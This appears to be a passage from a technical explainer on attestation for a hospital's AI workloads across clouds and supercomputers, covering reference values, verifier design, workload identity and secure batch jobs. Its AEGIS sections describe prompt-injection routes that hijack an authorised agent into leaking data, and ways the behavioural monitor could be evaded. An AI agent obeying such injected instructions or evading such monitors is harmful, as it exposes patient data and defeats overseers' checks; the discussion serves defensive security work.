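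Suppose the hospital allows three clouds, two CPU types, three virtual firmware versions for each pairing of cloud and CPU, four guest images and three GPU drivers. The number of values depends on how the evidence groups these parts:

| What each reference value covers | One memory size | Five memory sizes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole combination | 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 216 | 1,080 |
| Firmware and guest image together, GPU driver separately | 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 3 = 75 | 363 |
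| Each part separately | 3 × 2 × 3 + 4 + 3 = 25 | 97 |

The middle row resembles SEV-SNP with measured direct boot, where one launch measurement covers both the firmware and the kernel. Intel's separate registers are closer to the last row. Separate values are much easier to maintain, but a policy that lists those 25 values accepts all 216 combinations, including untested ones. If a new GPU driver is unsafe with an old guest image, the policy needs an extra rule to exclude that pair.

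### One rollout, two wrong answers

The approved values also have to change whenever the software changes. Suppose version 22 of the virtual firmware has a serious flaw and version 23 fixes it. The provider updates two clusters of 100 machines at different speeds, and each cluster has its own verifier with its own list of approved values.

| | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Machines on version 23 | 100 | 60 |
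| Machines on version 22 | 0 | 40 |
| Versions the verifier accepts | 22 | 22 and 23 |
| Good machines rejected | 100 | 0 |
| Outdated machines admitted | 0 | 40 |

Cluster A's administrator never added the new firmware version, while Cluster B's added it but forgot to remove the old one. The two mistakes are worse together than either is alone, because when every machine in Cluster A fails attestation, the agent moves to Cluster B. The move looks like a successful recovery to the hospital, but a scheduler that ignores firmware has a 40% chance of placing the agent on a flawed machine.

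Administrators should first add version 23 to every list, then update the machines, and finally remove version 22 everywhere by a fixed deadline. If the evidence contains a version number, setting a minimum helps, since "at least 22" accepts version 23 without an edit. Hashes have no order, so a launch measurement can't have a minimum, and someone has to add and remove each value.

Google faces this problem across its own data centres. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) attributes most failed attestations to bugs in software rollouts, not to attacks. Google automatically stops a rollout when failures rise and alerts its engineers. That would limit the damage in Cluster A, but it wouldn't reveal the problem in Cluster B, where the outdated machines pass attestation. To catch those machines, an operator has to compare the accepted versions with the versions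 it intends to run.

### Equal verdicts with different trust behind them

Once the lists agree, a "pass" can still rest on different parties at each site. For the hospital's three sites, it might look like this:

| Site | Who checks the evidence | Whom the hospital trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Its own building | The hospital's Trustee | AMD, and the hospital's own staff |
| Azure | The hospital's Trustee, using the chip's evidence and a virtual TPM | Intel, and Microsoft for the layer that contains the virtual TPM |
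| Google Cloud | Google's attestation service | The chip maker, and Google for the reference values and the comparison |

Google Cloud also maintains the appraisal policies for its service, so the hospital can't simply load its own policy there. The hospital can apply further rules, but only to the claims that Google includes in its token. The same limit affects other clouds. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* reports that customers often get evidence about the platform and the VM's launch state but little or none about the code running inside the VM.

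Support also varies within one provider. Google's overview of the service covers both AMD SEV and Intel TDX, but lists only AMD SEV for confidential Kubernetes nodes. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* says the service works only with AMD SEV on confidential VMs. Since the two pages conflict on TDX, the hospital should request a real token before it plans a deployment that depends on one.

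Settings with the same name may also differ between clouds. According to slides from FOSDEM (2026), some clouds don't offer secure boot, and only some let customers change the setting. A policy that requires "secure boot on" could therefore exclude one cloud entirely and give little assurance on another, where an administrator can turn secure boot off later.

MITRE's draft partly addresses this through the trust anchor categories described earlier. Spina and colleagues require each piece of evidence to include its category, so that a relying party can reject a "pass" that depends on the cloud provider. If the hospital checks every chip's evidence itself, its verdicts become more consistent, but it may be unable to use the Google site. If it accepts Google's verdict, it should record this as a separate level of trust and perhaps send only less sensitive work there.

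The exception can also affect other clouds, because Google Cloud designed its result tokens to work with their access systems. A workload can use one of these tokens to reach data or keys stored at Amazon. This is convenient for organisations that share data, but the safety of the key at Amazon then depends on Google's judgement.

A verifier in the hospital's own building would still depend on the chip makers' keys. CNCF (2025), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, asks whether companies could use TEEs without relying fully on those keys. A company could add its own signature to the evidence, but it can't inspect the inside of the chip to confirm the chip maker's claims.

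### One machine, many attesters

Attestation results can also differ within a single server. Many of Google's machines contain several roots of trust for measurement, each covering part of the machine. One might record what started on the main processor, and another what started on a smart network card, which has its own processor and firmware. Checking only the main processor would miss a compromised network card.

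Google handles this with a signed policy for each machine. The policy lists every attesting part, its unique hardware identity, the certificate that should vouch for it, its firmware and the measurements it should report. Google's control plane generates a new policy whenever someone repairs the machine or changes its intended software. Before the scheduler gives the machine a job, the check runs like this:

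1. The verifier fetches the policy from the machine itself and checks its signature.
2. It checks the policy's serial number against a local list of revoked policies.
3. It sends nonces to all the attesting parts. A management controller passes the requests on and returns the signed answers.
4. It compares each answer with the policy.
5. If everything matches, the machine receives short-lived credentials and can start work. If not, the repair system tries to reinstall its software.

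The policy is stored on the machine being checked, and its signature prevents changes. Storing it there means that an outage of a central policy database can't stop the scheduler. The verifier also keeps its keys and revocation list locally, so the check doesn't depend on any outside service.

This design can delay revocation. If an attacker restores both the old firmware and the old signed policy, the verifier detects this only if the old policy's serial number is on its revocation list. If the updated list reaches Cluster A at noon and Cluster B at three o'clock, then for three hours Cluster B may accept a machine that Cluster A rejects. Google can send urgent updates quickly, but a hospital copying this design would need to monitor the age of each cluster's list.

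Google requires every machine to match its own approved description, so the rule is the same for all machines but the reference values differ. This works better than one global list because a network card that is right for one server may be wrong for another. However, it makes the control plane that writes the descriptions very powerful. Google uses this approach to protect its own fleet, and a customer who distrusts Google gains little from a policy that Google signed.

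### Separating the platform from the service

Jing and colleagues try to spare customers from tracking individual machines. In their design, an infrastructure agent inside a TEE contains the checks for each type of hardware. The hospital attests this agent once and reviews its general policy. The agent then checks each machine and gives a private key only to those that pass. The hospital encrypts its deployment instructions with the matching public key, so an untrusted scheduler can choose a machine without reading or changing the instructions.

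Software on the chosen machine decrypts the instructions and hashes selected fields to create a service identity. The fields leave out details such as memory size, so copies of the same service on different machines have the same identity, and a client needs only one reference value for all of them. A service can check the services it depends on in the same way, even when the client can't reach them directly.

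The identity ignores command-line arguments, because changing their order would change the hash. Two copies of a service can therefore have the same identity but behave differently. For example, if a translation service took its log server's address from the command line, its owner could run one copy that logged to a safe server and another that sent every letter elsewhere. The hospital would have to require that settings like this go in a configuration file that the hash covers.

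The shared private key is another weak point, since one compromised TEE that holds it could expose every customer's instructions. The prototype runs on a research operating system called FractOS and leaves secure communication with devices to future work. It shows that stable identities are possible, but the hospital couldn't deploy it.

### Attesting the cluster itself

Verdicts also differ in how much of a cluster they cover. Confidential Containers attests each pod, while Edgeless Systems' Constellation puts a whole Kubernetes cluster, including its control plane, inside confidential VMs. *C8s* (2026) lets operators attest nodes, pods or a mixture of the two. It argues that per-pod isolation is burdensome for an organisation that has the whole cluster to itself, because the organisation has to adapt every workload. However, a "pass" for a node doesn't show whether its pods are isolated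 from each other, so a hospital that shares nodes with organisations it doesn't know needs the per-pod verdict.

Red Hat's confidential clusters, available as a developer preview, attest nodes as they join. The preview runs on Azure with SEV-SNP and OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. A controlling program, the operator, runs Trustee on a separate trusted machine or cluster and handles the process:

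1. It examines the operating system image and calculates the boot measurements to expect.
2. It registers the new node and creates a disk-encryption key for that node alone.
3. The node starts and sends its evidence to Trustee.
4. If the evidence matches, Trustee releases the disk key and the node joins the cluster.

The operator recalculates the expected measurements during cluster updates. This would have prevented Cluster A's mistake of keeping the old list after its machines changed. It helps with Cluster B's mistake only if the operator also removes the old values after the update.

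So far the preview attests only new worker nodes. Red Hat plans to extend attestation to the control plane and the machines used to set up the cluster, and to support Intel TDX and other clouds. Until then, an unattested control plane may manage attested workers. The hospital should treat the preview as a check on which machines may join the cluster, and still use per-pod attestation to protect the records from the cluster's administrators.

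### Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE

Most of the hospital's systems shouldn't have to parse hardware evidence. The patient database, for instance, only needs to verify that the caller is the discharge-letter agent. SPIFFE is a standard for naming workloads such as this agent. Each name consists of a trust domain, such as "hospital", and a path within it, such as "discharge-agent". A trust domain is a set of machines and workloads whose identities come from one authority. The workload proves its name with a short-lived certificate or token called an SVID.

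SPIRE, the reference software for SPIFFE, issues SVIDs in two stages. First, a SPIRE agent on each node proves the node's identity to a central SPIRE server, for example with a document from the cloud provider or a TPM. When a program asks for an SVID, the SPIRE agent checks local facts about the program. Otsuka and colleagues give its Unix user, Kubernetes service account and container image hash as examples. If these match the entry for "discharge-agent", the program gets that name. The name stays the same when the program moves to another node or cloud, as the database requires.

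SPIFFE is mature enough for real use. Otsuka and colleagues report that Block, a payments company, runs it in production with OAuth. But SPIRE's second stage relies on information from the operating system and Kubernetes, so a compromised kernel could obtain another program's name. Spina and colleagues warn that SPIRE's own checks don't meet their requirements for attestation. They suggest issuing and renewing SVIDs only while the machine's attestation verdict is "pass".

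*Federating Trust Perimeters* (Segat, 2026) describes one of two efforts to connect SPIFFE identities more directly to hardware evidence. Its experimental plugin lets SPIRE issue identities to programs on a node only after the node passes Keylime's TPM and file checks. These checks still provide more evidence about the node than about the individual program.

The other effort consists of two drafts for WIMSE, the IETF working group on workload identity across different systems. One would place attestation evidence inside a workload's identity token, and the other would link hardware evidence to an SVID through a chain. The group had adopted neither. If a token contained the evidence, a receiver could assess the workload for itself, but it would need verification code that it doesn't need with SPIFFE.

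### Federation between trust domains

Suppose the hospital's agent calls a translation service run by another company with its own trust domain. The two companies can federate by exchanging bundles, which contain the public keys used to verify each domain's SVIDs. The hospital's agent can then authenticate the translation service without a shared password, and both programs keep their own names.

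For the first exchange, the company can publish its bundle on a server with an ordinary web certificate, and the hospital can download it without prior arrangement. The hospital then relies on public web certificate authorities, so a fraudulent certificate could lead it to accept false keys. If the server instead identifies itself with an SVID, the hospital already needs the company's bundle to verify the server, so staff have to exchange the first copy some other way.

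Cloud providers offer a different method, workload identity federation. The calling program presents a token from its home domain, and a service in the other domain exchanges it for a token that is valid there.

| | SPIRE federation | Workload identity federation |
|---|---|---|
| What the domains share | Public keys | The address and keys of each accepted token issuer |
| What the receiver trusts | The whole foreign domain | Particular claims from a particular issuer |
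| Basis of the identity | Checks by a SPIRE agent on the same machine | Statements in the token |
| Identity after crossing | Unchanged | Translated into a local one |

Neither method gives the hospital hardware evidence about the particular translation program. With SPIRE, the hospital accepts the other company's procedure for issuing names. If that company checks only a Kubernetes account before issuing a name, while the hospital also requires a clean TPM report, their SVIDs look equally valid. The hospital can limit which names may call its agent, but it can't tell from a name how carefully the other company checked the machine.

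### Trust in verifiers is still set pair by pair

If the translation company does attest its machines and sends the hospital a signed verdict, the hospital still has to decide whether to trust the verifier that signed it. Segat examined the existing options and found that each pair of organisations still has to make this decision in advance. Under the IETF's architecture, a relying party either stores the verifier's public key beforehand or has the verifier attest itself first. The Keylime plugin and the WIMSE drafts have the same limitation.

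If *n* organisations each run a verifier and all want to accept each other's verdicts, they need

*n* × (*n* − 1)

separate trust settings. Ten organisations need 90, and fifty need 2,450. Whenever one of the fifty replaces its verifier's key, the other 49 have to update their settings. Any organisation that is late will reject good machines, or keep accepting verdicts signed with a stolen key.

Segat proposes a shared registry of verifiers on a distributed ledger, a record that many organisations maintain together. Members would vote to admit or remove verifiers, as they do with organisations. Everyone would read the same list, so fifty verifiers would need fifty entries. Individual connections wouldn't go through the ledger, so its slowness wouldn't delay each request.

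Segat has designed the system but hasn't built it or chosen a ledger. It plans to measure how quickly changes reach all members and to compare the ledger with an ordinary web server. The comparison is worth making because a signed list on a web server would also replace the 2,450 settings. With a ledger, though, no single member could secretly change the list or shut the others out.

Verifiers on a common list can also differ in strictness. Members could vote in a verifier that accepts outdated firmware, and everyone would then accept its "pass" results. The registry would have to record each verifier's policy as well as its key, and the hospital should keep the right to reject a verifier that the others have admitted.

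CrossGuard, a 2026 design by Patil, applies a similar idea to AI across several clouds. It combines mutual attestation between Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP machines with blockchain records. The records could help an auditor find out later which machines had accepted each other, but they can't correct a wrong verdict. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the paper appeared in a journal that shares its name with a former Elsevier title but has no connection to it. CrossGuard is therefore weak evidence that the problem has been solved. A talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) still listed trust between agents on different clouds among four open gaps.

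### Where to put the verifier

The hospital has five designs to consider. The first three differ in who runs the verifier. The other two, self-verifying evidence and a shared registry, can be added to any of those three.

| Design | If it goes down | If an attacker controls it | Who sees the evidence | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central verifier | No site can get new verdicts | The attacker can approve machines at every site | The hospital, in one place | Evidence may cross borders to reach it |
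| One verifier per cluster | One site is affected | One site is affected, if relying parties accept each verifier only for its own cluster | Staff at each site | Evidence can stay in its country |
| Independent service | Every site that uses it is affected | The attacker can approve machines for every customer | An outside company, which also learns when each machine was checked | The company's home country may have power over it |
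| Evidence with its own checking program | Stored programs still work, but new ones may be unavailable | A bad program affects one platform | Whoever runs the verifier | Depends on where the verifier runs |
| Shared registry | Members can use saved copies but miss changes | A bad verifier could gain acceptance everywhere | No evidence is shared, but members can see who takes part | Members in several countries have to agree on the rules |

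Intel Trust Authority is an example of an independent attestation service, which Patidar and colleagues describe as covering several clouds, national clouds, small remote sites and customers' own premises. Using one service to apply one policy removes many accidental differences between clusters and clouds. Intel Trust Authority is independent of the cloud provider but not of Intel, and it handles only platforms that Intel supports.

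The outage column involves a trade-off. Suppose any one verifier works 99.9% of the time, which means about 8.8 hours of failure a year. With a central verifier, all three sites lose attestation together for those hours. With three separate verifiers, the outages add up to about 26 hours, but each affects only one site. If the failures are independent, all three coincide for

0.001<sup>3</sup> × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 0.03 seconds a year.

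A faulty policy sent to all three at once would break that independence, so the hospital should update one site first and watch the results before updating the others.

For patient records, the best arrangement is one verifier per cluster, all using a single policy signed by the hospital. On Google Cloud, this means fetching the hardware reports directly where Google allows it. The policy should have a version number and an expiry time. If it expires after 24 hours, a verifier that stops receiving updates can use an outdated policy for at most a day before its verdicts become useless. Each verdict should include the policy version and who checked the evidence, so that the hospital's gateway can reject verdicts based on an old policy or a weaker kind of trust.

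The hospital should also run the same tests at every site. Every day, it could start the approved agent at each site, along with a second VM whose guest image it has removed from the approved list. The agent should pass attestation at every site, and the second VM should fail. At Cluster A, the agent would have failed on the day of the firmware update. To catch Cluster B's mistake, the hospital would also have to submit evidence from a machine that still runs version 22.

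## Attestation on supercomputers and shared batch systems

Suppose the hospital wants to train its own model on ten years of discharge letters. It needs 512 servers with eight GPUs each for six hours, and a public supercomputing centre can provide them. The hospital could ask for confidential VMs in a cloud, but jobs on a supercomputer usually run on bare metal, meaning directly on the operating system that the centre has installed on each node.

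### How a supercomputer differs from a cloud

*Secure HPC* (Nolte, Spicher et al., 2023) describes the usual shared system, where users log in and submit a batch script listing the resources they need and the commands to run. A scheduler such as Slurm assigns nodes, relying on the user's numeric ID to decide who may use what. All the nodes share a parallel filesystem, which spreads files over many storage servers. Only the Linux kernel's permission system separates one user from another, so the paper assumes that an attacker can become root on any node that users can reach. That attacker could then read other users' files and submit jobs under their names.

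The software also makes few checks of its own. Parallel programs typically exchange data through MPI, a standard message-passing interface. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) notes that MPI software neither encrypts this data nor authenticates the processes at the other end. GPUs keep the last job's data in memory until something clears it. Prout and colleagues' supercomputing centre, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, clears the GPUs after each job and never lets two users share a compute node. Some leaks remain, including file names in shared temporary directories and some direct traffic over InfiniBand, a fast network. The centre's measures separate users well, but they give a distant hospital no evidence that the centre has applied them.

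A TEE would help with only part of this. NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a confidential VM, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, so the centre would have to move the job from bare metal into one. In addition, everything Asad and Grunseid list as protected by TDX and NVIDIA's mode is inside a single server.

| Part of the supercomputer | Does a TEE on each node protect it? |
|---|---|
| CPU memory | Yes, inside a confidential VM |
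| GPU memory | Yes, on supported GPUs in confidential mode |
| Parallel filesystem | No, the job has to encrypt its files |
| Traffic between nodes | No, the job has to encrypt its messages |
| Batch script and job details | No, the scheduler can read them unless the user encrypts them |
| Choice of nodes and start time | No, the scheduler decides |

Encrypting traffic between nodes slows it considerably. Supercomputers use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another node's memory without involving that node's operating system. Confidential mode blocks these transfers to and from GPU memory (NVIDIA, 2025). At the speeds Chrapek and colleagues report for Hopper, moving 140 GB would take 47 seconds instead of 3.5.

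Nolte and colleagues leave MPI traffic unencrypted because even a small delay can slow a large job, and they argue that an attacker who intercepted the numbers being exchanged could do little with them. That argument is weaker for AI training, where the nodes exchange model updates computed from patients' letters.

Long jobs on Hopper's eight-GPU servers can also crash because each encrypted transfer uses a number that must never repeat under the same key, and these numbers can run out. As of August 2025, NVIDIA did not support changing the keys in this mode without restarting the VM. Operators should therefore save a long training run's progress regularly and plan for restarts, each of which requires new attestation.

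### One job from submission to clean-up

A job that requires attested nodes could combine the steps of an ordinary Slurm job with hardware evidence:

1. The hospital encrypts the letters and the training software on its own computer. It stores the keys in a key service outside the supercomputer.
2. It submits a signed batch script to Slurm and asks for 512 nodes from a partition, a named group of nodes, that the centre reserves for attested work. Slurm returns a job number, and the hospital tells the key service to release the keys once, for that job only.
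3. When enough nodes are free, Slurm assigns them. On each node it runs the prolog, a script that the centre controls, before any of the user's code.
4. The prolog starts a confidential VM. The VM creates a key pair and collects evidence from the CPU and the eight GPUs. The evidence covers the verifier's nonce, the job number and the VM's public key.
5. The verifier checks all 512 nodes and signs a list of the public keys that passed.
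6. The key service encrypts the data key separately for each VM on the list.
7. The VMs decrypt the letters in protected memory, train the model and write encrypted results.
8. The VMs delete their keys and shut down. Slurm then runs the epilog, a clean-up script, which clears the GPUs before the next job.

The hospital doesn't have to trust Slurm to keep the letters secret. If Slurm sends the job to an unapproved node, that node fails in step 5 and never gets the key. Slurm can still delay or cancel the job. A dishonest centre could also skip the epilog, so the VMs have to delete the keys themselves.

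### The arithmetic of 512 nodes

The job produces 512 × 8 = 4,096 GPU reports, plus 512 from the CPUs. Intel's service accepts at most eight GPU reports per request, so it would need 512 requests. The nodes can produce their evidence at the same time, but a verifier that took 10 ms per report and worked through them one by one would need

4,608 × 10 ms ≈ 46 seconds.

That delay is small for a six-hour job. False failures are a bigger problem. Suppose each healthy node wrongly fails attestation 0.1% of the time, perhaps because a service timed out. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one node fails is

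1 − 0.999<sup>512</sup> ≈ 40%.

If each GPU report had a 0.1% error rate, the chance of at least one error among 4,096 reports would be 1 − 0.999<sup>4,096</sup> ≈ 98%. An error rate too low to notice on one server can therefore stop most large jobs.

The hospital can't simply accept 511 good nodes out of 512, because the remaining node would receive patient letters too. If Slurm took ten minutes to find a replacement, the other 4,088 GPUs would waste about 680 GPU-hours. It is cheaper to reserve a few spare nodes:

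| Spare nodes | Chance of having fewer than 512 good nodes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.2% |

Three spares add only 0.6% to the size of the job, but they don't help when the failures have a common cause. If the centre updates its firmware without updating the reference values, all 515 nodes will fail attestation.

Slurm could also check nodes while they are idle and exclude failing nodes from the partition. This would find most faults before they delayed anyone. The check has to run after the previous job's clean-up, because that job's user may have tampered with the node. The hospital still needs a check with a new nonce when its own job starts.

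Repeating the check during the job makes false failures much more likely. At MITRE's default interval of 60 seconds, a six-hour job on 512 nodes involves

512 × 360 = 184,320 checks.

At the same 0.1% error rate, about 184 of these checks would fail wrongly, and losing a single node stops many MPI programs. To keep the chance of any false failure during the job near 1%, the error rate would have to be about one in 18 million. A centre could instead repeat a failed check immediately with a new nonce and pause the job if the node fails again. The job could then continue from its last saved state, with a spare node replacing the failed one.

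### Secure HPC at GWDG

GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany, already runs jobs on encrypted data in a similar way, but without TEEs. Nolte and colleagues designed the workflow for GWDG's existing cluster. The user encrypts the data, the software container and the batch script. The script contains a single-use token for Vault, a key management system that runs outside the part of the cluster users can access.

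The system image of the secure nodes contains a private key that decrypts these scripts. Before any user code runs, Slurm's prolog checks the user's signature on the script. The node then decrypts the script and uses the token to fetch the data keys. In a job with several nodes, one process fetches the keys and sends them to the others over a separate network partition that the switches enforce. The epilog unmounts the data and deletes the stored container key.

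If a thief used the token first, the real job would fail, which would reveal the theft. Vault also sends keys only to the network addresses of secure nodes, so a thief elsewhere on the cluster would not receive them.

None of these steps uses hardware attestation. The private key shows that a node has a copy of the secure image, but anyone who copied the image would also have the key. Nolte and colleagues therefore have to assume that the image server and the boot network are safe. They write that the key exists only on the secure nodes and the image server, but a less protected administration node delivers the images, so an attacker there could probably read the key or send a node a modified image. A TPM quote would reveal the modified image if the measured boot covered it.

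According to GWDG's current *Secure HPC* service page, each secure node must authenticate with its own private key before it can get the data. Separate keys limit the damage if one is stolen, but the page doesn't mention any hardware that protects them. Nolte and colleagues planned to examine TEEs in future work.

The workflow added an average of 6.63 seconds to each job over 1,000 runs. In a test that classified sleep stages from patients' recordings, the median time rose 3%, from 213.5 to 220 seconds. Programs that write data constantly can slow down much more. In one benchmark on a single node, encryption cut the speed of large writes by about 77%. With a different encryption method and ten nodes, the reduction was only 8%.

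### The HPE and LUMI trial

A trial on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, came closer to attesting nodes but lacked the hardware to do so. *Secure Workflows for HPC* (Richardson, 2022) presented the first demonstration, by the manufacturer HPE with AMD and CSC, the centre that operates LUMI. It ran speech-recognition software on encrypted data. Slurm sent the job to one permitted node, which decrypted the data in a temporary filesystem that the software wiped afterwards. The design identified the node with SPIRE and used a new encryption key for each job. Richardson listed a more secure hardware platform among the next steps.

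The trial led to public code, and CSC's *HPCS High Performance Computing Secured* (2024) describes its limits. LUMI provided no TPM, so the software used a dummy service that gave a node token to anyone who requested one. SPIRE could then issue the node a name, but this didn't verify anything about the machine. The project also didn't rely on Slurm to identify nodes, because it first had to establish whether Slurm was trustworthy. Encrypted containers didn't work because LUMI had disabled a kernel feature they need. The project instead encrypted the container while it was in storage and used encrypted folders for the data during the job.

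| Step | GWDG | LUMI code (March 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the user | Signature on the script | Unix account |
| Identify the node | Private key | Token available to anyone |
| Check the node's software | None; the centre protects the image server | None |
| Release the data key | Vault, with a single-use token | Vault, with a SPIRE identity |
| Hardware attestation | None | None |

HPE's *SPIFFE/SPIRE graduates enabling greater security solutions* reports that SPIRE runs in production in the management software of LUMI and several other supercomputers. Using SPIRE doesn't mean that their nodes have hardware attestation, since SPIRE can accept weaker evidence, as the dummy service shows. LUMI (2026) lists firewalls, SSH keys and Unix file permissions among its current security measures but doesn't mention attestation.

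CSC names TPMs and AMD SEV-SNP as possible replacements for the dummy service. However, supercomputer nodes usually have no TPM because they lack the physical space, according to *Setting Hardware Root-of-Trust from Edge to Cloud, and How to Use it* (Chabaud, 2022). Chabaud, who works for the manufacturer Atos, suggests running a TPM as software in the baseboard management controller, which every node needs anyway. He concedes that this would not match the certified security of a separate chip.

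Chabaud also warns against having nodes attest each other over the fast network, where the extra messages compete with the job's own data. If each pair of nodes in the hospital's job performed one check, there would be

512 × 511 ÷ 2 = 130,816 checks.

His alternative is to attest each node once and then give it a secret that the whole machine shares. Nodes encrypt their messages with this secret, and a node that can't decrypt them appears to have a hardware fault, which supercomputer software already has to handle. The secret shows that a node belongs to the machine but not that its software is still intact. One compromised node could also expose the secret, so the centre would have to replace the secret regularly. Atos had built secure boot and firmware updates at the time, but not attestation.

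### AEGIS and the hijacked agent

Even perfect evidence about 512 nodes doesn't show what an AI agent does on them. An agent that manages a researcher's experiments can typically use all of the researcher's files, credentials and computing time. *Attestation is All You Need*, by researchers at Texas Tech University and NVIDIA, describes a threat it calls the hijacked authorised agent, in which an attacker uses prompt injection or a compromised tool to make the agent misuse permissions it already has. The centre has to allow the agent's encrypted requests to the language model, and the agent can hide stolen data in them.

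The attacker can reach the agent in four ways:

| Route | How it works | What gave the attack away in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared filesystem | The agent reads a data file with hidden instructions | A forbidden path and an unapproved network address |
| Shared node | Another user's job leaves instructions in the temporary directory | A breach of the network rules |
| Compromised tool | A tool returns instructions with its normal output | Access to a sensitive file, and signs of data leaving |
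| Several agents | One hijacked agent leaves data in a shared folder, and another sends it out | A forbidden path, and a link between the two agents |

The paper's system, AEGIS, uses behavioural attestation, in which signed reports describe what a program did and a verifier checks them against a list of what it may do. It works like this:

1. A constraint profile sets out what the agent may do. It covers files, network addresses, tools, running time and memory, and the movement of data between projects. A person can write the profile or use a template, or a language model can derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs it and ties it to the Slurm job number.
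2. On each node, eBPF sensors record six system calls. These open, read and write files, connect to other machines, send network data and start programs.
3. Every second, a collector signs a report of the agent's actions and the amount of data it has moved.
4. A central verifier compares the report with the profile. It also compares agents with each other, and raises an alert if one agent reads from a path shortly after another has written to it.
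5. Slurm acts on the verdict. Depending on severity, AEGIS can slow the agent down, remove its access to shared files, suspend its job, or end the job and revoke its credentials.

On a real server, AEGIS detected each of the four attacks in all three trials, with a median delay of about 500 ms. Four simpler defences did worse on replays of the same attacks. Software that looks for data leaks on the network, a file audit and a strict sandbox each caught two, and a tool that analysed each agent separately caught none. AEGIS raised no alerts in six harmless workflows with 42 actions.

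The overhead depends on how often a program makes system calls. The first two columns of figures come from tests that repeated one call continuously, so a normal program would slow down less.

| System call | Extra time | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Open a file | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| Read a file | 28.3% | 22.1% |
| Connect to another machine | 4.04% | 3.9% |

The verifier used about 0.04% of the CPU at the one-second interval. In simulated workloads, total overhead was 0.33% for jobs that mostly calculate and 3.87% for jobs that mostly read and write data.

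### How far the AEGIS results go

The 500 ms delay follows from the design of the test. Each attack began halfway through a one-second reporting window, so the next report came half a second later. With a ten-second window, the delay was five seconds. An attack at the start of a window would take about twice as long to detect. The measurements stop at detection, so they exclude the time Slurm takes to suspend or end the job.

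The test attacks sent between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS caught them, but their payloads were tiny. At 10 MB per second, an attacker could send 5 MB in half a second, or about 1,000 discharge letters of 5 KB each.

The test used only four attacks, and the same researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules. Repeating the attacks shows that the software works consistently, but not that it would catch a fifth kind. The 42 harmless actions are also a small sample. If they were independent and typical, the false-alarm rate could still be up to 7% per action even though the test produced no false alarms, which matters because a busy agent might take thousands of actions a day.

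AEGIS may also be weaker by default than its headline result suggests, because its optional layer for recognising the text of known injection attacks is turned off. Without this layer, AEGIS caught three of the four attacks in the controlled tests and missed the compromised tool. Removing any one of three other checks also made it miss one attack, and a policy that covered only file paths caught none. These results suggest that success depends on having the right specialised check for each attack, although the paper describes its constraints as the main line of defence.

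All the tests on real hardware used a single node. The figures for up to 500 agents, where overhead reached 4.01%, come from a controlled test program, and the researchers call them trends rather than measurements of a deployment. They also doubt that one central verifier could serve thousands of busy nodes. This is a limitation because the verifier must monitor every agent to connect two that are working together.

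The sensors could miss some actions. RDMA moves data without the read, write and send calls that AEGIS counts, and Prout and colleagues found direct InfiniBand traffic hard to control for a similar reason. An agent could also leak data by logging in to the approved language-model service with the attacker's account. The connection would go to a permitted address, and AEGIS can't read the encrypted contents. A limit on outgoing data would reduce the loss, but the agent could still leak smaller amounts.

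The most important assumption is about whether an attacker can control the node. AEGIS assumes an honest kernel, collector, verifier and scheduler, whereas Nolte and colleagues assume that an attacker may gain root on any compute node. AEGIS can catch an agent that misuses ordinary permissions, but an agent that exploits a kernel flaw to become root could stop the sensors or sign false reports.

### Combining behaviour reports with hardware evidence

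A behaviour report and a TPM quote both carry signatures, but the signatures have different value.

| | AEGIS report | Hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Software on the node | A TPM or processor |
| What the signature covers | Files, connections and programs that the collector saw | Code that the machine loaded |
| After an agent reads a hostile file | Shows the forbidden actions that follow, if the sensors see them | Usually unchanged |
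| If an attacker becomes root | The attacker may be able to sign false reports | The key stays in the hardware, and the boot measurements stay the same |

The two kinds of evidence could form a chain. The node would measure its kernel, the eBPF sensors, the collector and the agent's constraint profile before the agent started. The collector would create a signing key, and the hardware evidence would cover the public half. The verifier would then accept behaviour reports only if that key had signed them. This would stop someone from replacing the collector with a program that always reports good behaviour. An attacker who took over the kernel later could still deceive the genuine collector, so the kernel would also need a monitor that it can't alter.

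AI Infra Summit's *Runtime Attested HPC Cluster Reference Architecture for Confidential Computing* (2025) outlines a similar combination, with repeated attestation of the kernel, the TEEs and the eBPF layer. It is a conference session abstract and gives no test results.

AEGIS has the centre watch the agent's system calls from the node's operating system. A confidential VM has its own kernel and hides those calls from the node, so the collector would have to run inside the VM, where the hospital controls the software. The centre wants to know that the agent isn't attacking other users, but the hospital doesn't want the centre to see patient data.

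The centre and the hospital could both accept a VM image containing a collector they have reviewed together. The centre would check the image's measurement before giving the VM access to shared storage, and the hospital would check it before releasing its keys. The collector would send the centre only verdicts, because even a list of file names could identify patients.
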